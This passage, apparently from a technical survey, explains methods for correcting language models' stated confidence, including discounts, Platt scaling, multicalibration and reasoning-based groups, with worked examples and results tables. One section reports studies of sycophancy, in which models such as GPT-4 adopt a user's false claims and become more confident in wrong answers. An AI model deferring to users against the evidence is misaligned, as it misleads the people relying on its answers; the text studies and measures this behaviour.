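Once a program can recognise a failure regime, it can lower the confidence of answers that probably belong to it and leave the rest unchanged. Applying one correction to every question is simpler but often achieves little. The next table shows results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on five of the question sets in Michael and colleagues' study. The last column multiplies each stated confidence by 0.87, which makes the model's average confidence over the five sets equal to its average accuracy.

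| Question set | Stated | Correct | Stated × 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 96% | 52% | 83% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% | 84% | 80% |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 92% | 97% | 80% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 83% | 99% | 72% |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 71% | 45% | 62% |

The average gap between confidence and accuracy falls only from 19.7 to 19.2 points. The correction narrows the gap on three of the sets but widens it on the science and reading questions, where the model was already underconfident. A more flexible curve could not separate the two trivia sets either, because the model's average stated confidence was 92% on both.

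Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, describe this limit exactly. They split the Brier score of a corrected confidence into three parts:

Brier = noise + hidden information + mapping error

Noise is the uncertainty that remains even with all available information about the question and the answer. Hidden information is the variation in accuracy among answers with the same stated confidence. Mapping error is the mean squared gap between the corrected confidence and the accuracy at each stated level, and it is the only one of the three that a correction map can reduce.

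The paper's example is a model that is right 80% of the time and makes all its errors by confusing minutes with hours. If it states 90% for every answer, its Brier score is 0.17. Lowering every figure to 80% reduces the score to 0.16 and the ECE to zero. The remaining 0.16 is entirely due to giving right and wrong answers the same figure. A correction that could recognise every answer with the confusion would remove it by giving those answers 0% and the rest 100%.

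### Why an increasing map cannot improve the ranking

Shen gives a short proof that a strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged. Let g be such a map and let two answers have stated confidences c₁ and c₂. Then g(c₁) is greater than g(c₂) exactly when c₁ is greater than c₂, and equal confidences stay equal. AUROC depends only on such comparisons between correct and wrong answers, so the correction does not change it. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives essentially the same proof.

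The same reasoning applies to deferral. Accepting the answers whose corrected confidence is at least τ is the same as accepting those whose stated confidence is at least g⁻¹(τ), the stated confidence that g maps to τ. A user could therefore have accepted the same set of answers before the correction by using a different threshold. If the best available choice was to accept 60% of the answers with an error rate of 10%, no increasing map can improve on it.

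A map can still change which answers pass a fixed threshold, sometimes abruptly. When Dey and colleagues adapted a map for a Qwen model to a set of mathematics problems, the highest corrected score fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516. At a threshold of 0.9, the share of answers accepted without review dropped from 73% to zero.

A map that decreases over part of its range can change how answers rank by confidence, and some scores seem to need such a map. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, answers were about 75% accurate when one confidence score was near 0.2, 63% when it was near 0.5 and 90% when it was near 0.8. But a small calibration set can easily produce a dip like this by chance, so a map that follows every dip is risky.

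### Why temperature scaling cannot go below one half

Shen also proves the limit on temperature scaling mentioned earlier, for models that state more than 50% for every answer and are right less than half the time. A confidence above 50% has positive log-odds, and dividing them by a positive T leaves them positive, so the average corrected confidence stays above 50%. ECE is at least the difference between this average and the accuracy, so ECE > 0.5 − accuracy for every possible T. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and test, the search for the best T ended at its upper limit of 100. The table compares the results with this lower bound on ECE.

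| Model and test | Accuracy | Floor | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, science | 33.7% | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, misconceptions | 22.4% | 0.276 | 0.283 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, misconceptions | 42.9% | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, science | 26.4% | 0.236 | 0.240 | 0.070 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, misconceptions | 24.8% | 0.252 | 0.254 | 0.073 |
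| Llama 3.2 3B, misconceptions | 41.6% | 0.084 | 0.089 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 3 1B, science | 25.5% | 0.245 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Gemma 3 1B, misconceptions | 23.7% | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.088 |

In the paper's figures, five of the eight ended within one percentage point of the floor and the other three were 1.5 to 3.0 points above it, although Shen writes that all eight were within one point. The limit on T accounts for part of the distance, since a temperature of 100 lowers 95% to 50.7%, not 50%.

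Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Qwen2.5 1.5B, which answered 42.9% of the misconception questions correctly. When accuracy is only slightly below one half, the floor is low and temperature scaling can give a tolerable result.

This limit matters for the kinds of question a model usually gets wrong, even if it is right most of the time overall. GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on average on the logic puzzles but got only 36% of them right. If its stated confidence was above 50% on every puzzle, a temperature fitted to the puzzles alone would still leave an ECE of at least 0.14.

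### Treating equal figures differently

The first limit applies to any increasing function of stated confidence alone. A correction that also depends on the regime can assign different values to two answers with the same stated confidence, which can improve the ranking. The model in the earlier example stated 80% on all 50 reading questions and all 50 logic puzzles, so its AUROC was 0.5. Correcting this to 96% for reading and 64% for logic ranks every reading answer above every puzzle answer. Of the 1,600 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one now has higher confidence in 864 and ties in 672, so AUROC is (864 + 672/2)/1600 = 0.75.

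The improvement comes entirely from comparisons between the two kinds of question. Two puzzle answers with equal stated confidence are still tied after the correction, and the correction does not help separate good puzzle answers from bad ones.

Dey and colleagues measured how much information a single score leaves out in four open models with three to seven billion parameters. They trained a predictor of correctness on the models' internal states and answer probabilities, then replaced its predictions with the best non-decreasing function of the original score. On 3,270 true-or-false trivia questions, this raised the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for every model, which means that estimates based on the single score were typically off by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. On a set of science questions, the increase was clear for only one of the four models. The original score was a probability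 computed by the model, so the amounts may differ for stated confidence.

Correcting stated confidence separately for each group can recover some of this information without access to a model's internal state. In one example from *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), ordinary calibration slightly increased the hidden error, while correcting each subgroup separately removed it.

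### Deriving the discount

The simplest correction for a regime is a discount, a reduction of the stated confidence in proportion to the estimated risk. The derivation below is plain arithmetic and does not come from a published study. Let c be the stated confidence, π the probability that the question belongs to the regime, and ρ the risk parameter inside it. The law of total probability splits the chance that the answer is right into two parts:

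P(correct) = π · P(correct | in the regime) + (1 − π) · P(correct | outside it)

Two assumptions supply the missing terms. Outside the regime the model is calibrated, so the chance there is c. Inside it the model is overconfident by the same proportion at every level of confidence, so the chance there is c(1 − ρ). The corrected confidence c′ is then

c′ = π · c(1 − ρ) + (1 − π) · c = c(1 − πρ)

Take a regime in which a model states 90% on average and is right 54% of the time. Its risk parameter is ρ = 1 − 0.54/0.90 = 0.4. The model now states 90% on a new question that belongs to the regime with a probability of 0.7:

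c′ = 0.90 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.90 × 0.72 = 0.648, or about 65%

Counting questions gives the same result. Of 1,000 such questions, 700 belong to the regime, and the model answers 378 of them correctly. It also answers 270 of the other 300 correctly, for a total of 648, or about 65%. If π were 0.1, the corrected confidence would be 86%. With a deferral threshold of 75%, the question with π = 0.7 would go to a human and the one with π = 0.1 would not.

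Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used the same step in *Probing the Improbable* to correct risk estimates for catastrophes. A report may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. They suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it were. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. They add that doubt about an argument lowers a very high probability just as it raises a very low one. Similarly, one can take a model's stated confidence at face value only if the question lies outside the regime.

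The formula requires π to be calibrated. About 70% of the questions to which a classifier gives a π of 0.7 must belong to the regime. This should also hold among the questions on which the model states 90%, since a model may state high confidence more often inside the regime than outside it. A user can check both on questions labelled by regime. The value of ρ also comes from a limited sample, so it has its own margin of error.

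If the model is also overconfident outside the regime, a second risk parameter covers that part:

c′ = c · (1 − πρ_inside − (1 − π)ρ_outside)

With a ρ_outside of 0.05, the 65% in the example becomes 63%. But the discount should not be used to raise confidence. On the reading questions above, the model stated 80% and was right 96% of the time, so ρ is −0.2. Multiplying by 1.2 corrects the 80% to 96%, but it would turn a stated 90% into 108%.

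### A discount or a shift in log-odds

The assumption that overconfidence is proportional is convenient, but other forms can fit the same data. The main alternative adds a constant b to the log-odds:

c′ = σ(logit(c) + b)

Platt scaling estimates such a shift if it is given a regime indicator as an extra input. In the example, a stated 90% has to become 54% for a question that certainly belongs to the regime. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20 and those of 54% are 0.16, so b is −2.04, which divides the odds by about 7.7. The two forms agree at 90%, where both were fitted, and differ widely elsewhere.

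| Stated | Discount, ρ = 0.4 | Shift, b = −2.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 59% | 93% |
| 90% | 54% | 54% |
| 60% | 36% | 16% |

The discount fits cases where an error affects 40% of the answers that would otherwise have been right, however confident the model is, so corrected confidence can never exceed 60%. A popular misconception might have this effect if the model repeats it with complete confidence. The shift fits cases where every question is harder than the model's stated confidence implies, but very high confidence is still evidence that an answer is right. It might suit long calculations, where a model states 99% if it has checked its result and 90% if it has not.

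The discount and the shift fit calibration answers at 90% equally well, so choosing between them requires answers at other levels. Out of 20 regime questions on which the model stated 99%, the discount predicts about 12 correct answers and the shift about 19, a difference large enough that 20 questions would usually be sufficient. At 60% the predictions are 7 and 3 out of 20, so telling them apart would take more questions. If accuracy is the same at every level, neither form is right and a single fixed confidence for the whole regime fits better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite comes close to this pattern over all its questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that its answers clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation between stated confidence and accuracy.

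Many models state too few different figures for such a comparison. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 87% to 97% of replies from small open models were at the top of the confidence scale. The choice of form makes little difference if new replies have about the same stated confidence as the calibration answers. It matters when, for example, the calibration answers cluster at 90% and a new answer has a stated confidence of 99%. With a threshold of 75%, that answer would be accepted under the shift but sent to a human under the discount. If undetected errors are the main concern, the discount is safer above the confidence level of the calibration answers, and the shift is safer below it.

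Either form works with an uncertain regime. For the shift, the law of total probability gives

c′ = (1 − π) · c + π · σ(logit(c) + b)

With π at 0.7, a stated 99% becomes 95% under the shift and 71% under the discount.

### Counting the same errors twice

Multiplying a model's stated confidence by one minus its error rate can count the same errors twice, because the stated confidence may already reflect them. Suppose a model states 60% on some kind of question and is right 60% of the time. It is calibrated and needs no correction. Its error rate is 40%, so the multiplication would lower its confidence to 36% and raise its Brier score on these questions from 0.240 to 0.298.

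The risk parameter avoids this because it compares accuracy with stated confidence. In this case ρ = 1 − 0.60/0.60 = 0, so the discount changes nothing. The mistake is easy to miss when a model states high confidence, because the error rate is then close to ρ. In the regime with 90% stated confidence and 54% accuracy, the error rate is 0.46 and ρ is 0.40, so multiplying by one minus the error rate gives 49% instead of the correct 54%. That formula is correct only if the model always states 100%.

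This mistake is easy to make on questions that sound impossible. Strong models' stated confidence is already about 25% on the unknowable questions in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test. Someone who assumed that three quarters of such answers are wrong and discounted for that would lower the 25% to about 6%.

A discount that was correct when measured can double count the risk after the prompt or the model changes. Suppose a user measures a ρ of 0.4 and then adds a sentence to the prompt, warning the model that it often gets such questions wrong. If the model then states 54% instead of 90%, the warning has already lowered its confidence by the full discount, and applying the old ρ as well would lower it to 32%. The same can happen without any action by the user if a new version of the model is more cautious on the same questions.

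Overlapping regimes cause a similar problem. A question about an obscure local event may count both as "obscure fact" and as "local event", each with a ρ of 0.4. If both labels apply to the same questions, using both discounts counts the same errors twice. One discount lowers 90% to 54%, and a second would lower it to 32%. A user should apply both only if accuracy on questions with both labels is that low, and should otherwise measure ρ for the combination directly.

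A program can also account for a detector's false alarms twice, which leaves confidence too high. In the earlier detector example, ρ was 0.50 for true members of the regime and 0.33 for the flagged questions, two thirds of which were true members. Using either 0.50 with a π of two thirds or 0.33 with no π lowers 90% to the correct 60%. Using 0.33 with a π of two thirds gives 70%, because the 0.33 already accounts for the false alarms.

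### A published correction of the same form

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar correct confidence with the miscalibration field δ̂, the average residual among similar questions, which is negative where a model is overconfident. The obvious method is to add the field to the confidence, but the result can fall outside the range of a probability. A confidence of 30% in a region with a δ̂ of −0.4 would become −10%. Their *range-aware correction* avoids this with one formula for each direction:

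- Where δ̂ is negative: c′ = c · (1 − tanh(α|δ̂|))
- Where δ̂ is zero or positive: c′ = c + (1 − c) · tanh(α|δ̂|)

Tanh is 0 at zero and approaches 1 for large inputs, and the positive number α sets the strength of the correction. In overconfident regions, the formula is a multiplicative discount with tanh(α|δ̂|) in place of πρ. In underconfident regions, it raises confidence by part of its distance to 100%, which avoids raising it too far. The researchers fix the field first and then choose α on separate validation questions.

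In the worked example the model states 90% and is right 54% of the time, so δ̂ is −0.36. With an α of 1.18, tanh(1.18 × 0.36) is 0.40 and the corrected confidence is 54%, the same as with the discount. But the same α applies to every region, whether the correction raises or lowers confidence. On the reading questions, where δ̂ is +0.16, it raises 80% only to 84%, although the model was right 96% of the time. Reaching 96% would take an α of about 6.9, which would lower the 90% in the other region to 1%. Adding δ̂ to the stated confidence would give the right answer in both cases. The range-aware correction therefore loses some accuracy in exchange for keeping confidence between 0 and 100%. A user with named regimes can avoid this loss by estimating a separate ρ for each.

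The choice between a discount and a shift is unsettled even within this study. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a shift to build the overconfident cluster in their artificial data, lowering the log-odds by 1, but they use a discount to correct real models.

They fitted temperature scaling and isotonic regression on the training questions and compared both with the correction, using the same 12 models and four benchmarks as before. They measured calibration with a smooth version of ECE, which averages over answers with nearby confidence instead of sorting them into bins. They scored the methods on all the test questions together and separately on the regions that the field marked as overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated.

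Both standard maps reduced the calibration error on the test questions as a whole, but their effect on the separate regions was less consistent, and they often made the well-calibrated region worse. This is expected of a map whose only input is the stated confidence. If a model states 80% in two regions of equal size and is right 60% of the time in one and 80% in the other, the best single output is 70%, which introduces a 10-point error in the second region. The range-aware correction reduced the error in both miscalibrated regions and did not harm the well-calibrated one.

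The method's advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was largest for the models and benchmarks where the field varied most. Correcting each region separately helped little when the field was nearly constant.

The comparison favours the range-aware correction in one respect, because the researchers used the same field to determine the correction and to define the regions on which they scored the methods. The improvement is real, since the test questions were new, but groups chosen independently of the field would give a stricter test. The experiments also used answer probabilities, which spread over much of the range from 0 to 1. Stated confidence takes far fewer values, so it gives a single map even less information.

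## Fitting a separate correction for each kind of question

The simple discount needs only one number for each kind of question, but its form is assumed. With more labelled questions, a user can estimate from the data how stated confidence relates to accuracy within each kind. The available methods fit between three and several dozen numbers, and those that fit more numbers need more labelled questions.

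### Adding the user's behaviour to Platt scaling

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. It is convenient to correct for because a program can often tell from the prompt that the user has suggested an answer. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) published the first correction for it in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*. They asked open models, all now old, the same questions with no suggestion, with a correct suggestion and with a random wrong one. On 3,900 reasoning and exam questions, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of three models by 7 to 20 percentage points, and correct ones raised it by 20 to 30. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy more, by 21 to 45 points, when four models had to predict how a conversation would end.

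Reading a model's explanation is a poor way to detect this influence. In a sample of explanations from one of the models, only 1.5% mentioned that the answer depended on the user's suggestion. The correction, called SyRoUP, therefore takes its information from the user's message, which it sorts into four categories: no suggestion, a suggestion alone, a suggestion with "about 20% sure", and a suggestion with "about 80% sure". It adds two terms for each category k to Platt scaling:

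logit(ĉ) = α · z + β + γ_k + δ_k · z

Here z is the model's score, such as the logarithm of its confidence, and α and β are the usual slope and constant. The *shift* γ_k raises or lowers the log-odds of every answer in the category by the same amount. The *slope term* δ_k changes how much the corrected confidence depends on the score. It is negative if a high score is weaker evidence of a correct answer after a suggestion than without one.

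In the next table, z is the log-odds of stated confidence, and the hypothetical model is calibrated when the user makes no suggestion (α = 1, β = 0). A suggestion adds a shift of −1 and, in the last column, a slope term of −0.5.

| Stated | No suggestion | Suggestion, shift only | Suggestion, shift and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 77% | 52% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 31% |

With the shift alone, the two answers stay 41 points apart. Adding the slope term reduces the gap to 21 points, which would be right if the model's confidence were less informative after a suggestion.

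The formula has ten coefficients, but two are redundant. The other eight amount to a separate Platt map for each of the four categories, with two coefficients per map. Plain Platt scaling has only two coefficients in total. Sicilia and colleagues compared the two methods by Brier skill score while varying how often the users' suggestions were right.

| Suggestions that were right | 0% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
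|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Platt scaling | 6.47% | 4.74% | 2.62% | 2.00% |
| Questions, SyRoUP | 7.34% | 4.85% | 7.32% | 13.14% |
| Conversations, Platt scaling | 1.04% | −0.24% | −0.16% | 1.40% |
| Conversations, SyRoUP | 6.67% | 4.31% | 2.28% | 6.16% |

On the questions, SyRoUP gained most when every suggestion was right, because accuracy was then much higher with a suggestion than without one. When 25% were right, the effects of helpful and harmful suggestions nearly cancelled out, and SyRoUP gained almost nothing. Its categories describe only what the user wrote. A program could also record whether the model's answer matches the suggestion, which would separate the answers the user may have influenced from the rest.

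All the scores in the table are based on token probabilities, and the evidence for stated confidence is weaker. On the conversations, SyRoUP raised the skill score of stated confidence from 0.99% to 2.23% when the users' own confidence was calibrated, but lowered the score from 0.94% to 0.06% when the users' confidence was not calibrated. The standard deviations were about one percentage point, so neither change is reliable.

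Sicilia and colleagues also refitted the map each time they changed the share of correct suggestions. Refitting matters in practice because the shift depends on how often users are right. A map fitted on specialists' suggestions will raise confidence after a suggestion, even when a beginner suggests something wrong.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Some models hardly need this correction. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 exam questions, first alone and then with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician who is confident that option B is correct. GPT-4 chose the claimed option 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. GPT-5 chose it 4% of the time, with no loss of accuracy. Even this 4% overstates the influence of the claims, because on 35 of those 47 questions GPT-5 had chosen the same wrong option before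 it saw the claim.

GPT-4 was also more confident, as measured by token probabilities, in the wrong answers it adopted (94.8%) than in its correct answers (86.9%). No increasing map can reverse this order, but a correction that takes the claim into account can lower confidence in the adopted wrong answers below confidence in the correct ones. GPT-4 also followed a larger share of the false claims in international law (94%) than in elementary mathematics (43%).

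Current models still differ. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, had language models estimate how strongly a user's message and a model's reply each supported a claim. They used 349 claims and about 32 messages for each, written so as to contain no new evidence. For each claim they fitted

logit(model's expressed belief) = α + β · logit(user's apparent belief)

and the score is the average β times 100. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about 0 in conversation and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 28. With a score of 28, a change in the user's apparent belief from 50% to 90% would move a model's expressed belief from 50% to about 65%.

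All the models deferred more when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true. The leading models then scored between 17 and 70, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. A correction for sycophancy may therefore need one indicator for opinions in conversation and another for assumptions in instructions. The slopes cannot be used in this correction because Botas and colleagues measured belief expressed in prose, not stated confidence.

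A model can be right to move towards the user's view, because the opinion of someone who is often right is evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, therefore measure sycophancy as how much further a model moves towards an opinion when it comes from the user than when it comes from an unnamed third party.

Atwell and colleagues also propose a correction for a model that states a probability before and after it receives new evidence. Isotonic regression corrects the first probability, and the method then scales the odds of the second by the same factor as the odds of the first. Suppose a model goes from 80% to 90%, and the regression lowers the 80% to 60%. The odds of the first probability fall from 4 to 1.5, so the odds of the second fall from 9 to 3.4, which gives 77%. They report that their method significantly reduced departures from Bayes' rule. But scaling the odds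 preserves the model's own update, so if the rise to 90% was only sycophancy, the correction does not fully remove it.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) found no clear evidence that training a model to be sycophantic damages its calibration on ordinary questions. Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. On 1,000 exam questions, the model's ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). A control model trained on correct answers had an ECE of 0.099.

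Sahoo then recalibrated all three models on 200 questions with *matrix scaling*, which uses 20 fitted numbers to adjust the probabilities of the four options together. On the other 800 questions, ECE was 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for the control and 0.060 for the original. The original model did worse than both others, which weakens Sahoo's interpretation of the gap between 0.042 and 0.037 as lasting damage. The training may also have been too weak to show an effect, since Qwen3-8B had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts beforehand. The exam questions contained no suggestions from a user, so the test provides little evidence about confidence when a user pushes for a wrong answer.

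### A separate map for each topic

SyRoUP works with a few categories that someone has named. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, extend the idea to topics that a program finds by itself. In their example, a model that always states 80% is right 65% of the time on one topic and 95% on another, so its errors cancel as they did for the reading questions and logic puzzles. *QA-calibration* requires confidence to match accuracy within each topic s:

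P(correct | confidence = p, topic = s) = p

To form the topics, a small language model turns each question and answer into a list of 768 numbers, and a program repeatedly divides these lists along one number at a time. Every answer falls into exactly one topic. The simplest correction, *QA binning*, then has three steps:

1. Sort the calibration answers in each topic by stated confidence.
2. Divide them into bins with equal numbers of answers.
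3. Replace each stated confidence with the accuracy in its bin.

Fitting a separate correction for each topic requires one number per bin in each topic, so ten topics with five bins each need 50 numbers. As the number of bins grows, each bin quickly has fewer answers. With 1,000 labelled answers, the paper's bound requires about 300 per bin to guarantee an error of at most 10 percentage points, which leaves room for only three bins in total.

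A second method reduces the noise by first fitting a curve with a shift and a slope for each topic:

logit(ĉ) = B₀ + U_s + (B₁ + V_s) · c

All topics share B₀ and B₁, and each topic s has its own U_s and V_s. The form is almost the same as SyRoUP's, but the fit uses *partial pooling*: it treats the topic terms as draws from a common distribution, which pulls the terms of a topic with few answers towards zero. A topic with five labelled answers gets nearly the average curve, and one with 500 gets nearly the curve its own answers would give. The method fits the curve on half of the calibration set, applies it to the other half and averages the results within bins. These averages vary less than averages of right and wrong answers.

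Manggala and colleagues tested the methods on the confidence that two open models, Mistral and Gemma, stated in their replies. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy within topics on the MMLU exam questions.

| Correction | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Platt scaling | 0.258 | 0.228 |
| Bins for each topic | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| One common curve, then bins for each topic | 0.160 | 0.161 |
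| Partly pooled curves, then bins for each topic | 0.149 | 0.151 |

Plain Platt scaling, which fits two parameters, achieved most of the improvement. Smoothing with a curve helped more than giving each topic its own curve, which reduced the error by only another 0.01. The comparison also favours the topic methods, because they were scored on the same topics they were fitted on.

The study reports a second advantage in deciding which answers to accept, measured by averaging the accuracy of the accepted answers over thresholds from 0 to 1. Platt scaling lowered Mistral's result from 0.255 to 0.126, whereas the pooled curves raised it to 0.306. But because the thresholds are fixed, the measure penalises any map that squeezes the scores into a narrow range, even if it preserves their order. The gain from the topic methods may partly reflect this.

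### One shift for each overlapping group

Many useful groups overlap, since a question can be about a local event and also ask for a number. *Multicalibration* means that confidence matches accuracy in every group at every level of confidence, even when groups share questions. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They formed groups by clustering similar prompts or by having a model answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt concerns mathematics.

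They start with a weaker goal, which is that average confidence should equal average accuracy in each group. This takes one constant λ_g per group:

ĉ = c + Σ λ_g, summed over the groups g that contain the question

One has to fit the constants together. Suppose that a model states 80% on 400 questions.

| Kind of question | Questions | Correct | Fitted separately | Fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
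| Neither | 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Local only | 100 | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Numerical only | 100 | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Both | 100 | 50% | 35% | 50% |

The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 25 points for all local questions and 20 points for all numerical ones. Subtracting both gaps from the stated confidence on questions that are both local and numerical gives 35%, which is too low because some of the error is counted twice. Fitting the two corrections together by regression gives 20 and 10 points, which are correct for all four kinds of question. Logistic regression also fits the corrections together, but as shifts in log-odds, which keeps the corrected confidence between 0 and 100%.

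This goal still allows errors to cancel within a group. If a model states 90% confidence on half of the local questions and 50% on the other half, and is right on 70% of each half, its average confidence for the group is correct, but both stated levels are wrong by 20 points. Multicalibration rules out this cancellation between confidence levels.

### Patching one group and level at a time

The standard algorithm for multicalibration corrects one combination of group and confidence level at a time. For a group g and a level v it calculates a *patch value*:

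patch value = (share of all answers that are in g and have confidence v) × (v − accuracy among them)²

It then replaces v with the observed accuracy for those answers and recalculates all the values. Each patch lowers the Brier score on the calibration set by exactly the patch value.

Suppose a calibration set has 200 answers, and the model stated 90% confidence in half of them and 70% in the other half. The answers at 90% include 40 to local questions and 40 to numerical questions. Twenty questions belong to both groups, and the model answered eight of them correctly.

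| Group | Stated | Answers | Correct | Gap | Patch value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 90% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 40 points | 0.0320 |
| Numerical | 90% | 40 | 25 (62.5%) | 27.5 points | 0.0151 |
| Local | 70% | 40 | 27 (67.5%) | 2.5 points | 0.0001 |
| Numerical | 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | none | 0 |

The first patch lowers the 40 local answers from 90% to 50%. This also changes the numerical group, because half of its 90% answers were local. The model was right on 17 of the 20 that remain at 90%, or 85%. The gap is now only 5 points, so most of the apparent problem with numerical questions came from their overlap with local ones. The algorithm continues with the largest remaining value.

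| Round | Answers patched | Number | Change | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local, at 90% | 40 | 90% to 50% | 0.0320 |
| 2 | Numerical, at 50% | 20 | 50% to 40% | 0.0010 |
| 3 | Local, at 50% | 20 | 50% to 60% | 0.0010 |

The second patch lowers the confidence of answers in both groups to 40%, their true accuracy. The third raises the confidence of purely local answers to 60%, also their true accuracy. The algorithm stops when the patch values within each group add up to less than a set limit. With a limit of 0.0005, it stops after the third patch and leaves the remaining numerical answers at 90% confidence, although the model is right on 85% of them.

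Each patch fits one number, but the algorithm chooses it from every combination of group and level, so it can easily fit noise. Detommaso and colleagues add several safeguards:

- They patch all answers at or below a level, or at or above it, so that each patch rests on more data.
- They use a small Platt map with two fitted numbers for each patch, since these larger sets contain different levels of confidence.
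- They stop when a patch would cover too few answers, or when the Brier score on separate validation questions no longer falls.

The table shows Brier scores averaged over four small, older models. The starting confidence score was the probability a model gave to "True" when the researchers asked it whether the answer was right. The groups were clusters of similar prompts.

| Correction | MMLU | BigBench | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA |
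|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 0.324 | 0.476 | 0.261 |
| Platt scaling | 0.228 | 0.246 | 0.204 | 0.236 |
| One shift per group | 0.224 | 0.243 | 0.205 | 0.235 |
| Patching, no safeguards | 0.252 | 0.259 | 0.305 | 0.252 |
| Patching with safeguards | 0.225 | 0.242 | 0.202 | 0.236 |

Without safeguards, patching did worse than plain Platt scaling on all four sets. With safeguards, it did about as well as fitting one shift per group, but neither method improved on Platt scaling by more than about 0.004, so the groups added little. They made almost no difference on OpenBookQA, a small set.

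### Groups based on the model's written reasoning

Clusters of similar prompts describe what a question is about. In October 2026, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, added groups that describe how the model reached its answer. They had Qwen3-8B reason in writing before it answered questions from four benchmarks. A larger model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, then read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, for example:

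- Does it express uncertainty about the answer or a fact needed for it?
- Does it seriously treat at least two answers as plausible?
- Does it check a key step, for instance by a second method?
- Does it end with a firm answer while leaving its own doubts unresolved?

Each question defines a group. The groups overlap, and patching treats them in the same way as topics.

A correction for each topic can miss errors within a topic. After one such correction, a set of answers on computer security had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible and 90.6% on the other 53 answers, though average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The percentages imply that the first group had 34 answers, so its accuracy has a standard error of about 9 points. The 41-point difference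 is much too large for chance alone, although Fedorova and colleagues presumably chose a striking case from the many combinations of topic and confidence.

The results on all the test questions do not depend on that choice. The table gives Brier scores, again starting from the probability of "True".

| Groups in the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
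| One set of bins for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

On three of the benchmarks, sorting questions into the ten reasoning groups alone worked better than sorting them into 27 to 42 topics, and adding the topics made almost no further difference. The exception was PopQA, where Qwen3-8B answered only 21% of questions correctly and topics were more informative than reasoning groups.

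Some of the gain may come from using a larger model to read the reasoning. When Qwen3-8B answered the ten questions about its own reasoning, adding the groups reduced the Brier score by about 5% to 9%. A version with no second model used only the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". It reduced the score by 7% to 9% on three benchmarks and by 1% on PopQA.

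The reasoning only has to differ between answers that are more accurate than their confidence suggests and answers that are less accurate. It can do this even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. However, the user must be able to read the reasoning. The experiments also used large benchmarks, with between 2,938 and 4,126 answers in each test set alone.

### When an added group helps

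Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding a group can lower the final Brier score only if either one of the group's patches at some point has a higher value than every patch from the existing groups, or the group is still miscalibrated when the algorithm would otherwise stop. If neither is true, the algorithm makes the same patches as before.

A new group can meet this condition by covering questions that belonged to no group, or by splitting a group in which opposite errors cancelled out, as in the computer security example. A group adds nothing if its answers are as accurate as all others with the same confidence, even if its subject is important.

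The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and adding a group can make the result worse. The paper gives an example with three equally common kinds of question.

| Kind | Accuracy | Starting confidence | With a group of kinds A and B | After adding a group of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| B | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

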